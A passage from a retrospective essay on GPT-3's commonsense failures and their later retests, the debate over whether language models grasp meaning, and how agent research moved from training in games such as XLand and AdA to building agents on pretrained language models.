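They ran most questions at two settings. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable next token. At the other setting, which Summers-Stay preferred, it sometimes picks a less likely one. The answer with the table saw came from temperature 0. At the other setting, GPT-3 had you take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. The results were reversed for another story in the article, about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3's continuation ended sensibly at temperature 0 but digressed to the Cremation Association of North America at the other setting. For each story, the article printed only the failed continuation.

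The grape juice story is better evidence for them, because GPT-3 failed it at both settings. In other versions of the story, where the glass held bleach, suntan lotion or a lubricant, GPT-3's most probable continuation put you in hospital, whereas with grape juice you died. The continuation seems to have depended more on the shape of the story than on what was in the drink.

Gwern explained failures like this differently. People usually mention details in writing because they matter, so a story that dwells on an accidental ingredient and a blocked nose reads like the start of a poisoning, and a model that predicts text should continue it as one. He also thought the test of a model's knowledge was whether any prompt worked. A failed prompt could never show that the model lacked the knowledge, any more than a sulking child's score on an IQ test shows a lack of intelligence.

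Marcus and Davis had expected this reply. They showed that GPT-3 called the drink safe when asked a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, though with only two options this is weak evidence of knowledge. They objected that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work, which is a fair complaint about a product. Gwern's rule is fair for judging what a model could do at its best, but it makes it impossible to establish that a model lacks an ability, since there is always another prompt to try.

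### The same questions, asked again

Marcus had already published a list of questions that GPT-2 got wrong. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a LessWrong post from 2020, describes trying them on GPT-3. The prompt set up a conversation with Stephen Hawking, who "answers your questions clearly and correctly", and GPT-3 answered them all correctly. According to the post, Gwern had rerun them more thoroughly, with the same result. So at least some of the failures from early 2020 disappeared with a larger model and a more helpful prompt, though it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

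Later retests were also hard to interpret because OpenAI might be correcting known failures. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about an absurd correlation. GPT-3 had once given rambling answers about Donald Trump's tweets and the price of krill, but by March 2022 it replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The writer suspected OpenAI of making such corrections. Repeated answers alone don't prove that, because newer versions of GPT-3 had become less variable in general.

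In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet* that larger models fix this kind of mistake. He took six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed in the *Technology Review* article and reran them on its current version. It got four right and one wrong, and one answer was questionable. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but never decline. They reran 80 questions and found a success rate of 50%, up from 45%. The new version got one question wrong that GPT-3 had answered correctly in 2020. Asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, it answered five.

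A gain of five points on 80 questions could easily be luck. But the comparison hides a larger change, because the 2020 figure combines two settings and the 2022 test used only one, with a temperature of 0.7, the same as Summers-Stay's. The first 21 stories that Marcus and Davis tried at both settings in 2020 and again in 2022 came out as follows:

| Test | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
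| 2020, temperature 0 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 8 | 4 | 9 |

At the same temperature, successes rose from two to eight, though the comparison is inexact because Summers-Stay had also changed two other settings. But the 2020 model had already managed 14 when the software always took its most probable answer. On these stories, switching off random sampling helped more than two years of development. Gwern had listed noisy sampling among the four usual causes of GPT-3's mistakes, and he was largely right here.

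The grading was also strict. In one 2022 answer about eating soup without a spoon, the model suggested asking the waiter for a spoon, or else using a fork or a straw. Davis and Marcus called the answer fine except for the fork, but marked it as a failure. They agreed that the new version was much less likely to give bizarre answers or change the subject.

Marcus then offered a bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander turned it down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to win. They disagreed less than they seemed to, since Alexander thought each particular failure would go away and Marcus thought there would always be new ones.

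Both turned out to be right about GPT-4. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a post from 2023, reports that GPT-4 correctly answered all 15 of the Marcus problems Alexander had listed. Readers soon found that it miscounted words and letters. Some also suspected that the old problems were in its training data. One reader replied that web pages about those problems mostly reproduced GPT-3's wrong answers, so training on them should not help much. Another had reworded a couple of the problems and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

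One comment under that post argued that if some class of easy problems stays hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that the models keep failing, which would be a better test than trading anecdotes.

### Ability and reliability since GPT-3

Even a benchmark like that would miss part of Marcus and Davis's complaint, because a model can have an ability and use it unreliably. If it gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, it will finish ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A small error rate also matters when a single mistake has serious consequences. In 2020 Marcus and Davis wrote that you can never really trust what GPT-3 says. The best models now deserve far more trust than GPT-3 did, but the complaint about reliability still applies, even though the grape juice example no longer does. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language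 Models*, the 2026 review, instruction tuning leaves most of the sensitivity to wording in place, so people still can't always tell in advance which prompt will work.

The forecasts that scaling would stall have done much worse. GPT-3 raised the LAMBADA scores that Bisk and colleagues had thought were levelling off, and GPT-4 solved all 15 of the problems that Alexander had listed. Google's 2023 tests of PaLM models that differed only in size provide a counterexample to nostalgebraist's forecast. The largest models could follow labels whose meanings the prompt had swapped, while the small ones could not. This skill is modest, but it looks like a new one rather than a cleaner version of something GPT-2 could do.

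The line of work that GPT-3 belonged to therefore did not stall. It is less clear whether pure text prediction would have stalled, because the systems of 2026 add much to the 2020 method. Developers further train the models to follow instructions and, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems. The models also write out long chains of reasoning and use tools such as search engines. LeCun could say that these additions are the different approach he had asked for, but his opponents could answer that they all depend on a large pretrained language model, which he had thought could not lead to intelligent machines. Brown and colleagues had expected pure prediction to hit limits and had called for some of these additions.

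### Why performance does not settle the question of meaning

Under Bender and Koller's definition, finishing the stories about grape juice and dining tables sensibly doesn't show that a system understands the words in them. The definition makes meaning a matter of how words connect to things outside language, and good answers are only more words. Bender and Koller applied this reasoning to machine translation. They wrote that if a system that had seen only separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as one trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it would instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who accepts this reasoning can apply it again each time a system succeeds at a new task.

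A model's failures also don't settle whether it understands language. Gwern pointed to surveys in which about 4% of people agree that lizard people rule the earth, and nobody concludes that those respondents don't understand English.

The disagreement is about what meaning is. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the idea that a word must connect to an object to have meaning. They argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and that a language model can capture these relations from text. On this view, someone who knows how "prime" relates to "divisor", "factor" and "infinite" knows most of what there is to know about it. Bender and Koller would call these relations a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning.

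No experiment is likely to decide between them, as one of GPT-3's odder abilities shows. Gwern reports that a user got it to match emoji with plausible colour codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on a screen. Piantadosi and Hill could take this as knowledge of colour, much like a blind person's knowledge that blood and tomatoes are similar in colour. Bender and Koller could say that GPT-3 had matched one set of symbols with another and had never seen red. Both sides would have predicted the same output. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, treats the dispute as an unresolved controversy to teach to undergraduates, and recommends that they work through the natural counter-arguments themselves.

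The octopus argument also does not cover most of the systems people now use. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn some meaning if its training connected text to something else, such as photographs or a record of which remarks had succeeded with a listener. The leading models of 2026 have trained on images and on people's judgements of their answers. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still think these models have learned what some words mean.

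## 2021 to 2026: whether the result had ruled out trained agents

The leading models of 2026 learn from people's judgements through reinforcement learning, which was also used to train the agents that some readers of the GPT-3 paper thought were obsolete. The paper showed that training on varied text could produce fast adaptation, but it did not test any agents. When it was published, nobody knew whether training on varied games could do the same, because each learning-to-learn agent of the 2010s had practised on only one narrow family of tasks.

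### Agents that adapted within minutes

DeepMind tested this on a large scale. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a 3D world in which software generates the tasks. Each task combines a landscape with a goal for every player, and the software builds the goals from a few relations, such as being near something, being on it, seeing it or holding it. One goal might be to stand near a purple cube or put a yellow sphere on a red floor. Hide and seek uses only the seeing relation, since the seeker's goal is to see the hider and the hider's goal is to stay out of sight. An agent earns reward for every moment its goal is met.

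According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last round of training played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, over 200 billion steps. Training on a fixed mix of tasks did not work, so the software kept choosing tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy for the agent. The finished agents earned at least some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that they had never played.

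Earning "some reward" is a low bar, and these were zero-shot results. To get good at a difficult new game, the agents needed about 30 minutes of further training, which changed their weights. Two years later, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) presented AdA, an agent with the counterpart of few-shot learning.

"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" added rules to XLand that the agent often could not see. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The agent had to experiment to find which objects to combine, and some combinations made the task impossible to complete in that trial. It got several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. As in RL², its memory carried over from one trial to the next.

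AdA trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. If each step is one decision and the agent makes 7.5 decisions a second, that is about 420 years of play. Bauer and colleagues then fixed the weights and tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, with up to 13 trials each. On over 80% of the tasks, its score improved with more trials. It typically tried combinations until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently.

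On 30 further hand-designed tasks, both AdA and human players improved from trial to trial, and AdA's scores generally rose at least as steeply as theirs. The players complained of lag, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast each learned than of who played better. AdA failed at a few tasks that people could solve. One required using an object as a tool to move another object, which AdA had hardly ever encountered in training.

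Larger versions of AdA did better on the first trial, and their advantage was greater when they had more trials to learn from. This closely parallels the GPT-3 paper's newest finding, that larger models benefit more from examples, so the pattern is not limited to models that predict text.

But scaling up was harder than it had been for language models. AdA learned much less when its tasks were picked at random from the pool. A version with 265 million parameters in its main network did worse than one with 23 million when both started from random weights. The larger version did better only after it spent its first 4 billion steps learning partly from a smaller agent that the researchers had already trained.

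### What each method needed people to build

AdA and GPT-3 both adapted to new tasks without changing their weights, but to very different ranges of tasks:

| | AdA | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 353 million | 175 billion |
| Training | 100 billion steps of play | 300 billion tokens of text |
| Source of the tasks | A generator that DeepMind wrote | Whatever people had written on the web and in books |
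| Information about a new task | Up to 13 trials, with rules to discover | Usually 10 to 100 worked examples |
| Range of new tasks | Goals and rules in one kind of 3D world | Translation, arithmetic, quiz questions, word puzzles and more |

AdA's training was less varied than the figure of 25 billion tasks suggests. That figure is 50,000 worlds multiplied by 500,000 games, and all the games use the same small set of objects and relations. To teach the agent anything outside that set, DeepMind would have had to add it to the simulator, whereas OpenAI could train GPT-3 on existing web pages that covered translation and arithmetic.

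Size may explain part of the difference, because GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters as AdA. AdA also had to find the information it needed, and a bad choice could use up a trial, whereas GPT-3 was given its examples.

These results refute the claim that only pretraining on text produces fast adaptation. The practical argument for text still mostly holds, because nobody at DeepMind had found a source of varied tasks as readily available as the web.

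### GPT-2 in a simulated house

If text contains so many tasks, a language model might be a good starting point for an agent, even for actions that involve no writing. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (Li, Puig and colleagues, 2022) tested this with GPT-2 in VirtualHome, a simulated house where an agent does chores such as putting two apples in the fridge.

The researchers described the goal, the visible objects and the agent's previous actions in English and gave this text to GPT-2. A small added component turned GPT-2's output into a choice of action. They then fine-tuned the whole system to imitate 20,000 demonstrations by a planning program that had privileged information about how each action worked.

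The hardest test used new combinations. Plates and fridges had both appeared in the training goals, for instance, but never the goal of putting a plate in a fridge. The paper's abstract advertises an improvement of 43.6% on such tasks, but this is relative to simpler kinds of network, so it combines the effect of pretraining with the effect of a better design. To separate them, Li and colleagues trained the same network from random weights. The percentages of tasks completed were:

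| Version | Familiar kinds of task | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's weights, fine-tuned | 87.6 | 58.2 |
| Random starting weights | 90.8 | 47.0 |
| GPT-2's weights, left unchanged | 51.2 | 17.0 |
| GPT-2's weights, with each input averaged into a single vector | 74.0 | 2.0 |

Pretraining improved performance on new combinations by 11 points but did not improve it on familiar tasks. The bottom row shows that the network could hardly handle new combinations when its input was not a sequence.

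To test whether the 11 points came from what GPT-2 had read about plates and fridges, Li and colleagues replaced every word with a random other word, so that "put one fork on the table" became "brought wise character trees fine yet". With all 20,000 demonstrations, the system completed 58.8% of the new combinations, as many as with ordinary English. With only 500 demonstrations, ordinary English did slightly better (22.2% against 18.6%). They concluded that pretraining had given the network a general ability to process sequences, which helps even when the sequence isn't language.

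All of these results came from imitating demonstrations. When Li and colleagues removed the demonstrations and trained the agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, the agent completed 0% of the tasks. They got further by letting it explore and then relabelling its failures. For example, if the agent was told to set the table but put an apple in the fridge, a program recorded a successful attempt at putting an apple in the fridge, and the agent learned from that. This brought the success rate on familiar kinds of task to 46.7%, and PPO then raised it to 53.7%.

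### Pretraining first, reinforcement learning afterwards

PPO's failure illustrates why the order matters. Suppose a task takes ten correct choices in a row, with 20 options each time, and the reward comes only at the end. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts, so in practice it never receives a reward and has nothing to learn from. An agent that already picks the right option half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and reinforcement learning can make those successes more common.

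Developers now pretrain a model on text and other data, fine-tune it to follow instructions, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. For problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, a program can replace the human judges. The model attempts each problem many times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely.

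To act, the model also needs ordinary code that runs the commands the model writes, adds the results to its prompt and calls it again until the task is finished. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this code a harness. With a harness, the model might search the web, read a page and correct a spreadsheet without anyone guiding it between steps.

The result resembles the agent that Gwern imagined in 2020, with reinforcement learning on top of a large pretrained network. DeepMind has also moved in this direction with SIMA 2, which uses the company's Gemini model to play a range of commercial video games. In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, the NYU games researcher Julian Togelius calls SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system to play multiple games had not succeeded.

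People kept building training environments after the turn to pretraining. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes "an entire supply chain" of companies that build them to teach language models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. OpenAI had set out to do much the same with Universe in 2016, but with agents that had not been pretrained.

Language models can now control robots too. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded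 every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor.

All the models did badly at some household chores. In 90 attempts between them, they got five dishes into the dishwasher and no laundry into the washing machine. Still, they were learning from a few trials, as AdA and RL² were built to do. They used a folder of notes as memory and were not trained from scratch in that simulator.

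In the same month, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked language models first and second in its index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every system designed specifically for robot control, although most of the tasks on real robots remained unsolved. Trained agents may still be useful as controllers that language models supervise. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, and did better when they supervised an already trained controller. Such controllers often come from reinforcement learning in simulation.

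### Was the games period a mistake?

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy* that the years of reinforcement learning on games had been "a misstep". Even then, he had doubted that games would lead to general intelligence, and had wanted an agent that could do the kind of work an accountant does. His own project, part of OpenAI's Universe, was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse.

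That project failed too, he said, because it came much too early. An agent that presses keys at random gets too little reward to learn from, however useful the environment. "You have to get the language model first," he said, and today's computer-using agents work because developers build them on top of one. He thinks that games were the wrong place to train agents and that agents should have come after language models, and the second criticism matters more here.

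Karpathy is right about the order only if an agent starting from scratch cannot learn what it needs by acting, however much training a laboratory can afford. PPO's score of zero in VirtualHome fits this. AdA is a partial counterexample, because software chose tasks of the right difficulty, so even an untrained agent earned enough reward to improve. But DeepMind could choose such tasks because it controlled everything in XLand, and nobody has that control over the web.

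Shunyu Yao gives a similar but more general diagnosis. His Princeton thesis, *Language Agents* (2024), is about language models that reason in order to act. His 2025 essay, *The Second Half*, divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, which are what the agent knows beforehand. Researchers spent years mostly on the algorithm, and OpenAI then worked on environments, including Universe. According to BestHub's summary of Yao's argument, real progress needed the prior knowledge in language models, and the choice of algorithm mattered less once agents had that knowledge.

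Yao also treats reasoning as a kind of action. Reasoning changes nothing in the world, but it lets a model apply what it has learned from text to a situation it has never been in.

Yao's account requires that knowledge from text carry over to acting in unfamiliar places. The scrambled-word experiment complicates this, because GPT-2 kept most of its advantage when the words no longer meant anything. But that experiment tested a small model on simple chores, and knowledge surely matters more for filing a tax return. Karpathy suspects that models have too much knowledge. He thinks it makes them worse in situations unlike anything on the internet, and he would like to strip most of it out and keep the problem-solving ability, including in-context learning, that pretraining also produces. Like Yao, he thinks pretraining should come first, but he values it more for this ability than for the knowledge.

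Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, disagrees with both of them. After interviewing him for *Richard Sutton* in 2025, Patel summarized his position: language models cannot learn on the job, and no amount of scaling will change that. On this view, once someone invents an architecture that can learn on the job, agents will learn as they go, as animals do, and will not need a separate training phase.

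Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. In Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his co-founder argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its picture of the world. This counts against XLand as well as GPT-3, since AdA did all its long-term learning in a simulator and its weights were then fixed. Sutton is defending learning from experience, which few trained agents of the past decade did in the way he wants.

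The main question is whether learning on the job requires changing the weights. A language model can already learn from its prompt, and the models in the robot test learned from their own notes. Sutton is right only if such methods reach a limit, perhaps because a skill that takes years to acquire won't fit into notes. Patel also finds the present approach hard to reconcile with rapid progress. He argues that if models were about to learn on the job, there would be little point in training them on every piece of office software beforehand.

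David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, wrote with Sutton in 2025 that experience would become the main source of improvement and would eventually far exceed the amount of human data used in today's systems. One of their examples was AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and then generated about a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. Because the human proofs came first, the example fits Karpathy's order as well as Silver and Sutton's forecast.

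Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to do without pretraining altogether. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, describes a system that will discover everything through its own experience, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. The best precedent is AlphaZero, which started with little more than the rules of chess, shogi and Go and learned to beat the champion program in each. But it had to train separately for each game, and each had exact rules and a clear winner. Silver needs a system that can move between fields without separate training or exact rules, and a way to measure progress where there is no clear winner.

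### Wrong goal or wrong starting point

GPT-3 gave no reason to think agents were the wrong goal. Brown and colleagues thought useful systems might have to take goal-directed actions. By 2026, the laboratories that had scaled up pretraining were selling agents.

GPT-3's results gave some reason to think that agents should not start from random weights in a game, because one pretraining run had produced more varied skills than any collection of environments had. But this was an inference from tests in which the model only wrote text. Li and colleagues provided more direct but modest evidence in 2022, an 11-point gain on chores using GPT-2. Much stronger evidence comes from recent agents, nearly all of which start from a pretrained model. Even that evidence is one-sided, since nobody has spent comparable sums on an agent trained from scratch. AdA, one of the largest such agents up to then,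 had one five-hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3.
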